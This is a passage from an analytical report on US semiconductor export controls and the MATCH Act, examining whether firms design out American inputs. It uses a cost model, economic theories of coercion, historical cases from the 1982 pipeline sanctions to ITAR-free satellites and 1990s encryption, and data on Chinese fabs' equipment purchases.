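The prospect of a law this year prompted a campaign against it in The Hague. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the proposal on 18 November, citing sovereignty and economic risks. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do everything in their power to get it scrapped.

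The European Commission took the same side. Around the start of December, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation and should not impose them on each other, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Commission has a direct interest because the EU's common list now contains the controls on ASML's newest DUV machines.

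Japan has at least as much at stake. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could all lose business. The Japanese government would also have to single out China in practice and apply a presumption of denial, both of which it resisted in 2023. It would need new legal powers if the United States insisted that it control re-exports.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the three measures to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

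By 8 December the outcome looked less certain. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the MATCH Act was too broad, needed changes and might have to wait until 2027. He still expected enough political support for further limits on exports to China. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December, and Congress aimed to finish the defence bill before the end of the year. If the final text leaves out the MATCH Act and Congress does not pass it separately, the act will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

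## When does it pay a firm to design out US inputs?

A toolmaker that loses a Chinese order because of American law may replace its American parts. It can also move production, give up the sale, or ask its own government to license the sale in place of Washington. Replacing the parts is often the most expensive choice, and under some rules the sale would still be restricted.

### What a company can do about a blocked sale

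Companies can replace an American technology in two ways. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, uses "design out" narrowly, to mean finding another supplier, and "design around" to mean inventing something that makes the American technology unnecessary. A toolmaker might design out an American pump by buying a Japanese one. The report's main example of designing around is China's work on advanced packaging, which joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one, reducing the need for the finest printing. The report argues that export controls have sped up both strategies. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers that lose sales to the controls, helped fund it.

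Moving production abroad works best against rules that cover only goods shipped from the United States. In 2022 CSET reported that Applied Materials made about half of its output in Singapore. The three largest American toolmakers had also told investors that they could supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from their foreign factories if necessary. The companies that CSET examined attributed their foreign production to skilled workers, nearby customers, government support and acquisitions. None cited trade tensions, but companies have little to gain from publicly admitting that they want to avoid controls. The foreign direct product rule has since largely closed this route, except for machines shipped from exempt countries such as the Netherlands.

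Giving up the sale costs little if other customers want the same product, as they did with Samsung's and SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory.

A licence from the home government is the cheapest solution for a company that can get one, because the company does not have to change the product. ASML could get such licences for its 1970i and 1980i machines from 2024. A licence helps only if Washington exempts the sale.

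### Chinese chipmakers, allied toolmakers and allied customers

A Chinese chipmaker can't give up the blocked machines, because it needs them to stay in business. It may also have little American business left to protect. By May 2021 the memory maker YMTC had reportedly kept more than 800 people working full time for two years on removing American technology. Industry sources told CSIS that YMTC also studied which foreign companies supplied parts to American toolmakers, and tried to buy from them directly. The removal work was under way well over a year before the October 2022 rules, so the fear of losing supplies was enough to start it.

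An allied toolmaker has more to lose, because it often has American customers and suppliers, and China is only one of its markets.

Allied customers, such as a European carmaker or a Japanese chip factory, may have no blocked sales but still worry that Washington could cut off something they buy. Suppose a factory puts the chance of a cut-off at 5% a year and the damage at $500 million. It would then pay up to $25 million a year to avoid the risk. It doesn't have to remove every American input, since a backup supplier may be enough.

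### A worked example

For a toolmaker, the decision to redesign a product comes down to a rough inequality. Redesign pays when

chance of escaping US authority × profit freed > one-off cost + lost quality + risk to US business

The profit freed is the profit on sales that Washington blocks but the home government would allow. The lost quality is the company's yearly loss from using worse replacement parts. The company adds up these yearly amounts over the period it cares about, discounting them because money next year is worth less than money now. Over five years at a discount rate of 8%, the total is about four times the yearly amount.

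In this invented example, a Korean company sells an etching machine for $10 million, with $3 million of controlled American parts inside. It could sell 20 a year to Chinese factories at a profit of $2 million each, and South Korea would allow the sales. The US controls therefore block $40 million of profit a year, or $160 million over the five years.

| Rule and response | Profit freed | Chance of escape | One-off cost | Lost quality | Risk to US business | Gain or loss |
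|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% threshold: replace a few parts | 160 | 90% | 20 | 12 | 10 | +102 |
| Zero threshold: replace every controlled part | 160 | 70% | 90 | 48 | 20 | −46 |
| Chip rule: replace every controlled part | 160 | 0% | 90 | 48 | 20 | −158 |
| Chip rule: build a whole supply chain without US technology | 480 | 60% | 2,090 | 48 | 20 | −1,870 |
| Chip rule: share that supply chain with 19 other companies | 480 | 60% | 190 | 48 | 20 | +30 |

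Under the 25% threshold, the company has to replace only $600,000 of American parts per machine, which cuts their share from 30% to 24%. It can choose the easiest parts to replace, so the cost is low. The main danger is that Washington tightens the rule afterwards, as it did for many machines in December 2024.

With a zero threshold, the company also has to replace the difficult parts, and missing even one puts the machine back under American law. Redesign would then pay only if the company could sell at least 29 machines a year instead of 20. A large Chinese market can therefore make redesign worthwhile even under a strict rule.

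Under the chip rule, a company that has replaced every American part still has a machine full of chips made with American tools, so the $158 million it spent doesn't free the machine from US controls. Replacing half of the chips wouldn't free it either.

### Why the broadest rule rewards a whole new supply chain

A toolmaker can escape the chip rule only by buying chips from factories that use no American equipment, software or technology. In the example, such a supply chain would cost $2 billion, and no toolmaker would build one alone. But the rule also triples the profit at stake for the toolmaker, because it blocks even machines that never had many American parts. The same factories could also supply every other company with the same problem, and the investment would pay off if at least 16 companies like this one shared the cost.

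Competitors rarely share costs on this scale, so a government is more likely to pay, and China's has the strongest reason to. Once the factories exist, the $2 billion no longer affects other companies' decisions. A Korean toolmaker could weigh its own $158 million of costs against an expected $288 million of profit and start buying from them. Many companies might then leave American technology at about the same time, after years in which almost none did. Similarly, CSET warned in 2022 that extraterritorial rules bind companies in the short run but encourage them to design out American technology in the long run. But allied buyers might distrust Chinese chips, and Washington could put the new factories on the Entity List.

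Home-government licensing also affects whether redesign is profitable. Redesign pays only when Washington refuses a sale that the home government would allow. If the Dutch government refuses a sale, removing American parts does not help ASML, because Dutch law still applies. If the Dutch government allows the sale and Washington exempts it, ASML can sell the machine as it is. So as long as Washington accepts the Dutch decision, ASML has little reason to redesign, whether Dutch controls are strict or lenient. It might still keep its American content low in case Congress withdraws the exemption.

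### Farrell and Newman: why companies stay, and what makes them leave

Political scientists have asked the same question about whole economies. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that global business tends to run through a few hubs. Banks joined the messaging service SWIFT because other banks already used it, and each new member made it more useful. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch its rivals, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut them off, which they call the chokepoint effect, even though nobody designed the hub as a weapon.

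The government also needs suitable laws and agencies. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to collect information and to cut countries off, if they agreed. On the internet, Washington could collect information without its allies' consent but had no legal means of making American companies cut other countries off. For chips, BIS and the foreign direct product rule provide such means.

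Hubs are hard to leave because a company that leaves alone loses the benefits and has to persuade others to follow. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay as long as they gain more than they lose by staying, and they add in a footnote that companies may make the same calculation. They think rivals such as China and Russia would erode American power slowly. Following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, they think change would come faster if allies left, because allies control important hubs or could build their own. This fits chipmaking well, since the Netherlands and Japan already have hubs.

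The weakness of the argument is that Farrell and Newman do not say how high the costs must rise before anyone leaves. They say they offer no precise predictions, and their argument is consistent with both slow erosion and no change at all. Their cases were finance and the internet, and they mentioned supply chains only briefly. Evidence against them would be allied companies leaving while American technology was still clearly better and Washington had not increased the pressure, or nobody moving after Washington had pressed harder for years and good alternatives had appeared. Farrell has since written, in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, that America is no longer the only power with chokepoints, so a company that leaves American suppliers may only exchange one dependence for another.

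### A formal theory of coercion and fragmentation

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a similar idea mathematically in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Their model has one dominant country, the hegemon, and many others. First, each government sets taxes and subsidies for its own companies. Next, the hegemon makes each foreign company a take-it-or-leave-it demand and threatens to cut off the company's inputs if it refuses. The company then accepts or refuses, and production takes place. The demand can be for money, a change in what the company buys or sells, or a political concession.

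A company accepts as long as

value with the hegemon's inputs − cost of the demand ≥ value without them

The hegemon raises its demand until the firm is equally well off accepting or refusing. If a firm is worth $100 million with American inputs and $70 million without them, Washington can demand concessions worth $30 million, and the firm ends up with $70 million either way.

The company's government expects its companies to keep only what they would have had without American inputs, so it tries to raise that amount. If it subsidises a domestic alternative and bars companies from using the American one, the alternative grows and improves, and the company might be worth $80 million. In the basic model, every government does this, their countries all stop using the hegemon's inputs, and the hegemon loses all its power. Each country that leaves also makes the shared system less useful to those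 that remain, which pushes them to leave too. Clayton and colleagues show that every country would have been better off without the coercion.

The hegemon can avoid this by committing to demand less. If Washington could credibly promise to take only 10% of the company's value, the company would keep $90 million, more than the $80 million it would have with the domestic alternative. Its government would let it continue using American inputs, and Washington would get $10 million instead of nothing. On this view, rules that bind only the hegemon can increase its power. Offers of closer integration are also safer than threats, because they raise the value of staying with American inputs.

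Complete decoupling is an extreme result, and Clayton and colleagues present it as one. In their general version, governments only tend to move away from the hegemon. They also find that a little diversification can go a long way. If a hegemon cuts off its supplies, the price of the foreign inputs that a buyer needs rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s)) to the power of 1 ÷ (σ − 1)

Here s is the hegemon's share of the buyer's foreign supply, and σ measures how easily the buyer can switch between foreign suppliers. For financial services, where switching is hard, they use 1.78 for σ. The price then rises about 19-fold if the hegemon and its allies control 90% of the supply, but about 8-fold if they control 80%. For goods in general they use 6, and the price rises by less than 60% in both cases. Diversification should therefore matter most where the American share is close to total and substitutes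 are poor, as in chip design software. Diversification protects customers who fear a cut-off, but it does much less for a toolmaker under the chip rule, because the toolmaker has to remove American technology completely.

In a companion paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) study whom a hegemon should threaten, and open with the choice between pressing ASML and pressing the Dutch government. Small companies give in easily, because each one ignores how dropping a rival technology makes that technology less useful to the others. A government takes this effect into account, so it is harder to push. But the hegemon can threaten a government with losses across its whole economy to change the behaviour of a single industry, which makes the government the better target when the hegemon has little hold over the companies it wants to influence. Washington's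 decision to press the Dutch government over ASML's EUV machine in 2019 fits this. The theory also implies that a toolmaker cannot escape pressure simply by removing its American parts, because Washington can still press the toolmaker's government through other industries.

The main theory assumes only one hegemon, but China can punish the same companies, as the Nexperia case showed. It also leaves out the years it takes to build a new chip supply chain, during which a government may give in. The estimates of American power use 2019 data for broad sectors, so they can't show how much of that power comes from chipmaking tools.

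If Clayton and colleagues are right, we should expect allied governments to spend more on alternatives to American technology after Washington makes threats, and less when it credibly limits itself. The money should go mainly to inputs that the US supplies almost entirely. It would count against the theory if allied spending did not respond to American threats, or if it went mostly into reducing dependence on China. China's subsidies are a poor test because, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out, replacing foreign chipmaking equipment was already official Chinese policy before Washington began tightening its export controls in April 2018.

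## Did earlier controls lead firms to design out?

Firms have previously had to choose between keeping a controlled input and making a sale that the controls blocked. Since the early 1980s, the United States, Germany and Japan have each used control over parts, chemicals or software to restrict what companies in friendly countries could make or sell. Some companies replaced the controlled input. People still disagree about how much business the controlling country lost, and for how long.

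### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

In 1981 the Soviet Union was preparing a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had won orders for much of the equipment. The Congressional Research Service (1982) put possible orders for this and related pipelines at $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, large enough to matter to whole industries during a recession. The turbines that would move the gas used rotors designed by the American company General Electric (GE).

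On 29 December 1981, after the Polish government imposed martial law, President Reagan stopped licensing exports of oil and gas equipment, computers and electronics to the Soviet Union. GE could no longer ship rotors, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique held a GE licence to make them. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign companies that used American patents and licences, and to foreign affiliates of American companies, according to a Congressional Research Service fact sheet.

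The European governments refused to cooperate. Britain used a 1980 law on trading interests to forbid several companies to comply, and France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to deliver the compressors it had built. West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts. In response, Washington cut several of the firms off from American goods. In August 1982 the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* judged that the sanctions had made the pipeline a matter of national prestige for Moscow and had given it a chance to divide the alliance. Washington had offered the Europeans American coal and Norwegian gas instead, but according to RFE/RL neither was available in the quantities needed. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. The Europeans had kept their contracts, and the pipeline went into service about a year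 later.

American exporters did lose sales. When the sanctions began, Multinational Monitor (1982) put the loss in high-technology contracts at $100 million a year. In the best-known case, Caterpillar lost an order for pipelaying tractors to Komatsu of Japan. Nollen's *Business Costs and Business Policy for Export Controls* (1987), which drew on interviews with executives and officials on both sides of the Atlantic, concluded that even the measurable costs to American business far exceeded the government's estimates.

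Caterpillar lost a Soviet customer, and Soviet buyers had reason to avoid American suppliers after 1981. But there is little sign that European turbine makers designed out US inputs by dropping GE's technology. Alsthom remained a GE partner into the 1990s, and GE bought the Italian turbine maker Nuovo Pignone that decade. GE's designs were good, the ban on foreign firms had lasted less than five months, and European governments had shown that they would protect their companies from it.

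### The 1987 study and the de minimis rule

In the 1980s the United States was the only Western country that required foreign companies to get its approval before re-exporting its goods, foreign products that contained its parts, or products made with its technology. Foreign products needed approval if they had any American content at all. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set up a panel to study the effects, and it published *Balancing the National Interest* in 1987.

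The panel surveyed American companies, and the 170 that replied made about 28% of the country's high-technology sales abroad. They reported on the twelve months before May 1986:

- 52% had lost sales primarily because of export controls
- 26% had seen customers in friendly countries turn down deals because of them, in more than 212 cases
- 38% had existing customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier

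More than half expected such cases to become more common over the next two years. The panel noted that some people called the process "de-Americanization". These figures should be read with caution because the companies stood to gain from looser controls, customers rarely explain why they choose one supplier over another, and a customer who says he would prefer a German supplier may keep buying from American ones.

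The panel's study of scientific instruments is better evidence, because the rules changed twice in a short time. In April 1984 the Commerce Department removed licensing requirements for about half the categories of analytic instruments, and eight months later it reimposed controls on many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, the panel's analysts found that exports rose about 7% above the level they would otherwise have reached, then fell 12% below it. Licensing reduced sales, but a year and a half of data cannot show whether customers redesigned anything.

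Another survey covered the foreign distributors and manufacturers approved to receive American goods under bulk licences. After the Commerce Department told them in 1985 to set up internal controls that American officials could inspect, 32% dropped out within a year. Of those, half left for unrelated reasons and 40% because of the expense or because they refused to comply. Most kept buying under other kinds of licence, so the immediate loss of business was small.

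The panel also found that many foreign companies avoided the rules without redesigning their products. Independent foreign firms filed only about 10% of the applications for re-export approval, and American companies and their affiliates filed the rest. The National Academies concluded that most independent firms either did not know the rules or did not take them seriously. Their governments would not help Washington enforce the rules, so a firm could keep using American parts without applying for approval. A toolmaker that did this today would risk a denial order.

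Consultants to the panel estimated the total cost of the controls at $9.3 billion a year, including $5.9 billion in lost sales to other Western countries. The panel published the figure as a frame of reference and did not base its findings on it. The National Academies' follow-up study, *Finding Common Ground* (1991), attributed the economic harm "almost entirely" to the controls that America's allies did not share.

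On 23 March 1987, soon after the first study appeared, the Commerce Department introduced percentage thresholds to replace the rule that any American content counted. These thresholds became the de minimis rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official history, *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008), attributes the change to a major trade dispute with allies, who objected to American claims over products with trivial American content. It does not mention the study, but Multinational Monitor (1987) named the Academies' report as one of two events that shaped export control policy that year. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, complained that commercial greed was threatening six years of work.

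Beyond a threshold, the panel advised Washington to drop re-export approval entirely for countries that adopted common controls, much as the 2024 equipment rule exempts 33 countries. MRS Bulletin's *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* (1987) quotes a panel member from Hewlett-Packard as saying that a requirement no other country imposed encouraged foreign buyers to look elsewhere for equivalent parts. In 2008, the Bureau simplified the calculation partly to reduce the pressure to "design out" American items.

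### Satellites built to escape American arms rules

The best-known case of designing out concerns the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department uses to control military goods. ITAR has no de minimis threshold, so a single part on its munitions list can allow the US government to restrict where a foreign satellite is sent, including where a customer may launch it.

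*The International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (Mahon, 2008), a student paper at the US Army War College, traces how commercial satellites moved on and off that list. President George H. W. Bush moved the simpler communications satellites to the Commerce Department's looser rules in 1992, and President Clinton moved the rest in 1996. By then Chinese rockets had destroyed two American satellites in failed launches. American companies had helped the Chinese investigate, and members of Congress feared that their advice would also improve China's missiles. Congress put all satellites back under ITAR in 1999.

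The US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue then fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* found a drop from 83% to 50% for commercial communications satellites alone. It reported that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to US export rules since 1999, and that Arabsat and Telesat Canada had moved orders to the European company Astrium because of licensing delays. It estimated the total loss at $2.5 billion to $6 billion.

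The French company Alcatel gained most. In 2002 it began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, built without parts from the American munitions list, so that customers could launch it on cheap Chinese rockets. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. The European and French space agencies helped pay for the satellite, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008).

Parts makers were also changing suppliers. An executive at the Canadian company Com Dev told Via Satellite that the company had cut its US purchases because waiting three months for a licence to buy a connector was too long when a part took ten to twelve months to build. He said European satellite makers penalised suppliers whose American parts affected their programmes. Rob Peckham, a former president of the launch company Sea Launch, disagreed, saying ITAR mattered in only a small percentage of cases.

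The US government surveyed the US space industry in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). Of the 995 organisations that had exported space products or services under US controls, 22.5% said the controls had encouraged foreigners to "design out" American products or avoid buying them. Among all 3,780 organisations surveyed, including those that did not export, 257 reported this. The respondents were American suppliers describing their customers' behaviour, and the answer covers customers who bought elsewhere as well as those who redesigned a product. Exporters' estimates of their lost sales from 2009 to 2012 totalled between $988 million and $2 billion, though most who reported a loss put their own below $2 million.

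Some of the survey's comments describe designing out in the strict sense. One respondent said that European companies asked local suppliers to copy its products, and that the copies then competed with the originals in the United States. A large American company with a foreign parent built a replacement circuit outside the United States so that a French product would not be subject to ITAR.

### Hoffner's rebuttal

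The story of the ITAR-free satellite helped persuade Congress to loosen the rules, and CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures* has since retold it in the debate over Nvidia's AI chips. Hoffner (2020) argued in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that people had greatly overstated the design-out effect.

His most damaging point is that the American share recovered while the rules stayed the same. The share was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, a year before the government loosened the rules. The comparison in the official reports ended in the mid-2000s.

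He also blames the collapse of the dot-com boom. Iridium and Globalstar, two American satellite operators, went bankrupt, and another planned network was never launched. American manufacturers depended on such customers, so the crash could have hurt them more than it hurt European manufacturers. The Space Review acknowledged the downturn and found that American manufacturers' revenue had fallen by 35%.

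The timing of the figures further weakens the original story. Satellite makers' revenue counts in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so the 1996–98 figures cover satellites ordered in the early 1990s. Hoffner says these were mostly under ITAR, but he overlooks the partial move to Commerce in 1992, which the House Select Committee that investigated the Chinese launches also records. The earlier period was therefore somewhat freer than he allows. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite flew in April 2005, so if Alcatel's share was measured by revenue, its doubling by 2004 came from the company's ordinary satellites. Some customers may have chosen those to avoid American licensing, but the satellites still contained American parts.

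Thales Alenia Space, which took over Alcatel's satellite business, had abandoned the ITAR-free line by 2013. A State Department investigation found that the best-selling model, the Spacebus 4000, had contained controlled American parts all along. Several American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had sold parts to Thales without the necessary licences. The company had failed to remove all American parts despite a strong incentive to do so and public money to help.

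Hoffner's case is convincing for complete satellites but weaker for components. The American share of finished satellites is little guide to connectors, filters and sensors, which were easier for European firms to replace. When the Bureau ran its survey, the overall share was at or near its peak, yet more than a fifth of exporters reported that foreigners were avoiding their products. The recovery also doesn't prove that the rules did no harm, since the share might have been higher without them.

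In November 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's rules. American satellite parts now count towards the ordinary de minimis threshold for friendly countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* keep the zero threshold for China, so a satellite with American parts still cannot fly on a Chinese rocket without American permission.

At a conference in Colorado in April 2026, Thales Alenia Space said that it still spends more than $100 million a year in the United States and expects no reduction soon, according to de Selding, in *Thales Alenia Space*. It called American export rules a risk that it had learned to manage. The company had reason to sound reassuring at an American trade event, but $100 million a year is a lot for a company that once advertised products without American parts. If the original story were right, it would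 by now buy little there.

### Missiles and "German-free" arms

France had the same problem in 2018, when it wanted to sell Egypt SCALP cruise missiles for its Rafale fighter jets. The missile contained an American component controlled under ITAR, and the US government refused permission. The defence minister, Florence Parly, told parliament that France depended on American goodwill whenever its weapons contained American parts, and that it wanted to reduce that dependence. MBDA, the missile's maker, was to develop a substitute for the component.

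Redesign made sense in this case because one part blocked the sale of an expensive weapon, the French government wanted the sale and would support the work, and a European company could plausibly make the part. Missile makers do not publish their parts lists, so it is hard to establish from public information whether MBDA has since removed every controlled American part. The dispute had threatened Rafale sales to Egypt, but Egypt ordered 30 more in 2021.

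European governments' export controls have also given firms in other European countries a reason to design out their parts. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The ban covered German parts in weapons that British and French companies were building for Saudi customers. Managers in the defence industry had already begun to talk of "German-free" products, and in early 2019 Airbus was reportedly planning to remove German parts from its C295 transport aircraft, although they made up only about 4% of it.

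France and Germany settled the matter in October 2019 with a threshold of their own. If German parts make up less than 20% of the value of a French weapon system, Germany will not object to its export unless the sale threatens its direct interests or national security. The same rule applies to French parts in German weapon systems, though the agreement excludes some sensitive components. Like the American thresholds of 1987, it answered complaints about small amounts of content, but the two governments negotiated it and it binds both. The agreement gave French companies a reason to keep buying German parts, but it did not help British companies, which had been among the hardest hit.

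### Japan's chemicals and South Korea's factories

On 4 July 2019 Japan ended bulk licences for exports of three chemicals to South Korea and began requiring approval for each shipment. South Korean chip and screen makers used all three: hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning, photoresist for the light-sensitive layer on a wafer, and fluorinated polyimide for flexible screens. Japan cited security concerns, but South Korea saw the move as retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour.

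South Korean companies changed suppliers even though Japan never banned these exports and kept approving licences. The South Korean government also spent heavily on domestic materials. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020, as the Korean firms Soulbrain and SK Materials expanded production. These imports had still not recovered when Japan ended the restrictions in March 2023.

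Photoresist was much harder to replace, since a small change in the chemical can ruin a chipmaking process that took months to tune. South Korean factories bought some from a plant in Belgium that a Japanese company partly owned. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a Japanese supplier, expanded production in South Korea, and Sumitomo Chemical decided to build a plant there. The American company DuPont also invested. Japan remained by far the largest supplier, but some of the production whose export the Japanese government could have blocked had moved to South Korea.

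South Korean companies were protecting themselves against a cut-off that never happened. They had no foreign law to escape, because Japan had not claimed authority over anything South Korea made.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The case closest to AI models is encryption software, which the United States treated as a munition until the end of 1996. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American companies could easily export mass-market programs only with 40-bit keys, but they could sell 128-bit versions at home. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 300 million billion billion times as many.

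Companies such as Netscape therefore sold a browser with strong encryption in the United States and one with weak encryption abroad. In August 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit Netscape key in about eight days with ordinary university computers, which made the weakness public.

Foreign developers faced few obstacles. Cryptographers had published the main methods, and a good programmer could write them into software. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote a free encryption library that became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the internet still uses. The German company Brokat sold banks an add-on that gave strong encryption to customers with export-grade American browsers. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of the products used strong algorithms. American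 companies also developed encryption abroad. The security firm RSA, for example, opened an Australian subsidiary to do so beyond the reach of US rules.

The count of foreign products does not measure lost sales, and many of those products would have appeared anyway as internet use grew. American industry groups had predicted losses of tens of billions of dollars, yet Microsoft and Netscape kept most of the browser market. Customers wanted the whole browser and could add foreign encryption to it. Brokat's product, for example, replaced the controlled function and left the American browser in place.

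In January 2000 the US government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. The controls had lasted long enough to create foreign suppliers for one layer of software, but not long enough to end American dominance of the rest.

### What the cases share

| Case | What firms replaced | How the pressure eased |
|---|---|---|
| Gas pipeline, 1982 | Little among European turbine makers | Washington withdrew the ban in November 1982 |
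| American parts in the 1980s | Some suppliers; amount uncertain | Thresholds from March 1987 |
| Satellites | Components, and one model that still had American parts | Return to Commerce rules in 2014 |
| SCALP missile | At least one American component, according to French plans | No general settlement |
| German parts in arms | Reported plans at Airbus | 20% threshold with France in 2019 |
| Japanese chemicals | Most hydrogen fluoride, some photoresist | Japan restored easier licensing in 2023 |
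| Encryption | The encryption layer, but not the browser | Retail exports freed in 2000 |

Firms replaced what was easy to replace, as the decision model predicts. They replaced hydrogen fluoride before photoresist, and connectors before whole satellites. Where the American product was clearly better, as with GE's rotors, firms kept it and relied on their governments.

Delay and uncertainty mattered as much as refusal. Com Dev objected to waiting for a licence, and South Korean chipmakers moved away from Japanese inputs although Japan was still approving shipments. Companies were planning products they would sell years later, and getting a licence on time one year did not assure them of future supply.

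In most of these cases, the controlling government relaxed its controls before many firms had permanently stopped using that country's inputs. Threats to design out worked partly as lobbying, and the exporting country's own industry usually conveyed them to its government. The record is therefore better evidence of how firms respond in the first years of a control, when they still hope for relief, than of how they would respond to twenty years of steady pressure.

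Washington has instead tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment. Com Dev could avoid ITAR by buying a Canadian or European connector, but replacing one part does not free a toolmaker from the December 2024 chip rule.

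## Are chipmakers and toolmakers designing out US inputs now?

Chinese chipmakers have replaced the most US inputs because they can avoid American controls more easily than allied toolmakers can. A Chinese chipmaker only needs a machine that Washington cannot stop it from buying, such as one from a Chinese supplier, even if the machine contains American-derived chips. An allied toolmaker would have to remove those chips from its machines. Only a few anecdotes suggest that Dutch, Japanese and Korean toolmakers are replacing US inputs, while American toolmakers have kept their technology and moved production abroad.

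### What Chinese fabs buy

Chinese suppliers provided between a fifth and a little over a third of the equipment that Chinese fabs acquired in 2025, depending on how analysts count. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the share at 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021, and projects 39% for 2030. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, counts machines installed, where the share rose from about 25% in 2024 to 35%. A Korean newspaper report, ETNews's *One in three machines in Chinese chip plants is "made in China"* (2026), cites one Chinese research firm's figures of 23% of spending and 35% of machines. If the two figures cover the same purchases, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

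Estimates for earlier years differ even more. For 2023, Whitney and colleagues cite a domestic share of 40%, Gregory Allen calculated 9.6% in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, and the brokerage Bernstein estimated 15%. Comparing the 40% for 2023 with Yole's 23.2% for 2025 would suggest, contrary to the general view, that Chinese toolmakers lost market share.

Company accounts give a rough breakdown of the $49.3 billion that China spent on equipment in 2025. The American figure comes from Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, which summarises an analysis by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The Japanese figure comes from Xinzhixun's *Localisation rate doubles in four years* (2026), a Chinese account of another Nikkei story. The ASML estimate is the company's equipment revenue multiplied by the 29% China share given in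 KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

| Suppliers | Sales in China | Rough share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | Nearly $19 billion | Up to 38% |
| Chinese toolmakers | About $11 billion | 23% |
| Five largest Japanese toolmakers | About $9 billion | 18% |
| ASML | About $8 billion | 16% |

This estimate of the American share is too high because the three companies' revenue includes servicing and some business outside chipmaking. The companies' financial years also end in different months, and the table leaves out smaller foreign suppliers. Even so, American companies were probably still the largest group of suppliers to Chinese fabs three years after the October 2022 rules.

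Chinese fabs have replaced the machines that were easiest to replace. Xinzhixun, citing the research firm MIR, reports that the domestic share of spending on etching machines rose from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025, and on cleaning machines from 23% to 30%. Domestic suppliers still have less than a quarter of the market for inspection machines. Lithography remains one of their weakest areas, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), an update of CSET's market data. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology in 2019 and now aims for 70% domestic equipment, but it still depends on foreign machines for its advanced memory, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

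No Chinese company has had more reason than Huawei to avoid American suppliers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the network of fabs around Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported that more than half of the equipment came from American companies. Many fabs in the network were not on the Entity List, so they could buy most machines legally.

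In 2025 Chinese officials turned the preference for domestic machines into a requirement. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) describes an unpublished rule that at least half of the equipment for new capacity must be Chinese. Chipmakers seeking permission to build or expand a plant must use their procurement tenders to prove that they meet it.

The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push* lists Japanese, South Korean and European companies among those hurt by the quota, which applies to more than American machines. The five Japanese toolmakers in the table sold 12% less in China in the year to March 2026 than the year before, their first joint decline, although the Chinese market was flat. The three that make wafer-processing machines sold 20% less. Some of this may be the result of stockpiling in 2024, but a fab that needs half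 its machines to be Chinese will drop a Japanese one as readily as an American one.

### How much of this predates the controls?

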